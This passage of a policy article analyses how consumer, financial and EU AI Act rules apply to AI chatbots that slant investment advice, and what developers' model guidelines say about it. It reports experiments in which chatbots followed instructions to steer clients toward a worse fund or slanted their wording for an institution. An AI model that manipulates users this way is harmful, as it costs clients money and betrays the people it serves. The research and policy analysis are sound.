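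The proposal distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by accident. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal targets designs that put an undisclosed objective ahead of the user's own. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a model that habitually presents gains first if no developer intended it to. The proposal isn't settled policy. The consultation closed on July 31, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the FTC as processing the comments on that date.

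The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by telling them what its model is designed to do. A notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough. In comments on the proposal, Sayyed (2026) finds this consistent with established FTC policy and court decisions. However, disclosing the bank's stake did not weaken the chatbot's influence in the index fund experiment, so a clear notice might satisfy the law without protecting the client.

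### Stricter rules for financial firms

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, the information an investment firm gives its clients must be "fair, clear and not misleading". A firm that mentions an investment's potential benefits must also give a fair and prominent indication of the risks. If it quotes past performance, it generally has to cover at least the previous five years, or the product's whole life if that is shorter, in complete 12-month periods. A broker's chatbot therefore can't tell a retail client only that a fund is "up 60% from its low". The rules still give firms some choice over the order in which they present information and whether they describe outcomes as gains or losses.

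The UK has kept the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard. Since 2023 its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has also enforced the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must communicate in a way that customers can understand and, where appropriate, test whether customers have understood. A firm that finds customers consistently underestimating a risk has reason to change its chatbot's answers, even if every sentence in them is true.

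In the United States, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires brokers' communications to present risks and benefits in a fair and balanced way. Brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers must also follow Regulation Best Interest, and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care. Greubel and colleagues point out that brokers can't satisfy Regulation Best Interest through disclosure alone. Brokers must also consider costs and reasonable alternatives, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products isn't in the customer's best interest.

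Which rules apply depends on who runs the chatbot and what it does:

| Rule | General chatbot | Bank's or broker's assistant | Licensed adviser using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer directive | Covers promotion of the chatbot or other products; unclear for ordinary answers | Applies | Applies |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Applies to the developer's commercial conduct | Applies, though banking regulators police banks | Applies, alongside the SEC's rules |
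| MiFID II and the UK Consumer Duty | Normally don't apply, because the developer isn't a regulated financial firm | Apply to regulated services | Apply |
| FINRA's "fair and balanced" standard | Doesn't apply | Applies to brokers | Applies to brokers; other advisers owe a fiduciary duty |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Applies | Applies | Applies |

A bank has further duties when its assistant gives personal advice. Greubel and colleagues say that a chatbot that recommends a particular fund based on an investor's circumstances would generally be giving investment advice under MiFID II, so the firm would have to check that the fund suits the client. A chatbot that recommends only a provider, as theirs did, might not trigger that duty, even though a worse provider also costs the client money.

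MiFID II also stops firms from rewarding staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. A firm doesn't need to reward a chatbot, because it can program the chatbot to favor a product. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to such programming.

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on frameworks such as the Consumer Duty. FINRA says its standards apply whether a person or a machine writes the message. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest in technology they use with investors. The EU's markets regulator warned retail investors the same year about relying on public AI tools, but the warning places no duty on the tools' developers.

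### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to general chatbots as well as financial firms, and Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

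Suppose a broker instructs its chatbot to give true odds but lead with gains and attach "I can't be certain, but…" to every warning. The ban's first condition is that the chatbot uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Under the European Commission's guidelines, deceptive techniques include presenting false or misleading information, and manipulative ones typically exploit cognitive biases. The broker's instructions could well meet this condition.

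It is harder to say whether the guidelines cover accidental slant. They cover systems that learn to manipulate from their training data, or by exploiting the human feedback used to train them, even if no one intended it. But they exclude "merely incidental" manipulation when the provider has taken suitable precautions. If training on users' ratings taught a model to hedge warnings more than encouragement, a regulator could treat that as a learned technique even if the developer called it incidental.

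The technique must also materially distort behavior, or aim to. That means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. The European Commission says that an informed decision requires understanding each option's risks and benefits, and cites the Court of Justice for the principle that accurate information can mislead. Because the impairment has to be substantial, a chatbot that hides the size of a possible loss might meet this test, but one that says "rose in eight" instead of "fell in two" probably wouldn't.

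Ordinary persuasion is lawful. Under the guidelines, it differs from manipulation because the persuader is open about their aims and gives people relevant, accurate information. *Recital 29* of the Act, which helps explain the ban, also protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising. A broker could therefore let its chatbot openly promote a fund, but would have more trouble defending secret instructions to make warnings sound doubtful.

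Finally, the changed behavior must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Financial harm counts, and the harm need not be intended. Suppose the slant leads a client with €20,000 in savings to put an extra €2,000 into shares, which then fall by 30%. The client loses an extra €600, which an authority might not consider significant. Across a million such clients, the loss is €600 million. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. A small shift in many people's choices could therefore fall outside the ban.

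Harm from too much caution is even harder to establish. If a chatbot's warnings lead a client to keep €20,000 in an account that earns 2% a year, the client has about €29,700 after 20 years. At 6% a year, the money would have grown to about €64,100. The client may have missed out on more than €34,000, but cannot show that any money was lost, and nobody could have promised the 6%.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this law postponed rules for high-risk systems but didn't roll back anything already in force. The law also added two prohibitions, on child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, which apply from December 2, 2026 and don't affect financial or medical advice. Greubel and colleagues note that the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't expressly include personalized investment advice.

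The amendments do affect who supervises a chatbot. As the Council of the EU (2026) explains, the EU's AI Office has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. A broker that builds its chatbot on another company's model generally remains under national supervision.

Developers of the most capable models can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, and focuses on strategic attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers. A widely used adviser reaches a large population, but a tendency to write "just $8,900" is far from a strategic attempt to influence it.

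### What developers ask of their models

Some developers' rules go further than these laws. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids Claude to intentionally create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, even if no one suffers significant harm. Claude may choose what to emphasize, for example to be kind to a grieving person, as long as it doesn't mislead them. It should also express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Companies that deploy Claude can restrict what it discusses, but they can't direct it to act against its users' basic interests.

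The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibit deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. They also list selective emphasis as a way of steering users toward an agenda. But that passage concerns the assistant's own agenda, so it applies less directly when a broker wants to promote a fund.

The two companies' rules on uncertainty also differ in emphasis. Anthropic asks for calibrated confidence, while OpenAI tells its models to express doubt in everyday language by default and give figures when someone asks for them. Everyday language is natural in conversation, but it makes the model's uncertainty easier to misjudge than figures do. The Model Spec also ranks a confident correct answer above a hedged one, which discourages needless caveats.

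Google has concentrated on measuring manipulation. Its safety framework lists harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, and Akbulut and colleagues developed the tests behind the manipulation results Google published with Gemini 3. They note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents. Testing whether a model can manipulate people is useful, but it doesn't establish how the model should word a 75% chance.

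There is little direct evidence on whether models follow these rules, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Every model tested in *JANUS*, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, slanted its wording when given an institution's goal. The chatbot that steered people toward the worse index fund ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, and its success suggests it largely followed its instructions to do so. Neither experiment was designed to test OpenAI's rules, and a newer or larger model might have refused.

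A developer that breaks its own published rules could face legal consequences. Under the EU's consumer directive, a trader may mislead consumers by failing to keep a commitment in a code of conduct it has publicly agreed to follow. But the commitment must be firm and verifiable, and a developer can argue that a document about how its model should behave is only an aspiration. The International Center for Law & Economics examined the major AI providers' public statements and concluded that the FTC may lack a workable basis for enforcing its proposal, because liability usually requires a material claim, promise or omission.

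### How broad should the rules be?

The main problem with a broad ban on misleading framing is that all advice has to be framed somehow. If regulators could punish any wording that shifts people's choices, developers would have no safe way to describe a risk. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) makes a related objection, that the FTC's proposal is mistaken about how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

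The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also warns that vague rules make it easier for officials to pressure developers improperly. That concern is strongest for political questions, where the government has an interest in the answer. It is weaker when a broker hides the size of a possible loss to sell a fund, since the law already restricts misleading sales claims.

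Proving intent is also difficult. A secret instruction to lead with gains is good evidence if a regulator can obtain it, but when a slant comes from training, there is no such instruction to find. Rules based on effects avoid this problem, though they may punish a developer for a slant it had no reason to suspect. An audit can address both difficulties by changing only which fund pays a fee and checking whether the adviser's wording changes with it. If it does, the regulator has evidence of steering without having to prove intent, and a company that has seen the results and changes nothing can no longer say that it didn't know.

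Strict liability could also make advice worse. A company that fears lawsuits may attach the same disclaimer to everything, so that clients can't tell which risks are uncertain. Or it may attach the disclaimer only to its warnings, which can lead optimistic clients to take more risk. A rule that rewards caution regardless of the evidence would encourage such disclaimers, so regulators should treat unjustified doubt as potentially misleading too.

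Legislators also have to decide whether to regulate manipulative methods or their results. Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act and the code of practice define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They argue that manipulation also wrongs people by undermining their ability to reason, whatever they choose, and developers can observe a model's methods before release. But in their experiments, how often Gemini used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was. A regulator that only counted suspicious phrases could therefore penalize an ineffective chatbot while missing a more persuasive one.

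Greubel and colleagues propose a much narrower rule. If one of two equivalent products pays less whatever happens, a firm shouldn't recommend it without documenting a reason specific to the client. They also propose keeping records of the recommendations and alternatives, and using unusually low customer satisfaction to trigger an audit. In their experiment, satisfaction with the neutrally presented chatbot averaged 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, so many people who received bad advice were evidently quite happy with it.

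This rule would be easy to enforce because it requires no judgment about wording or attitudes to risk. But it would do little about most choices where presentation matters, because a volatile fund isn't simply worse than a savings account. For those choices, it would be more practical to require any operator with a financial stake to give the same types of figures, over the same period, for each option. Regulators could check that without deciding how much risk a client should take.
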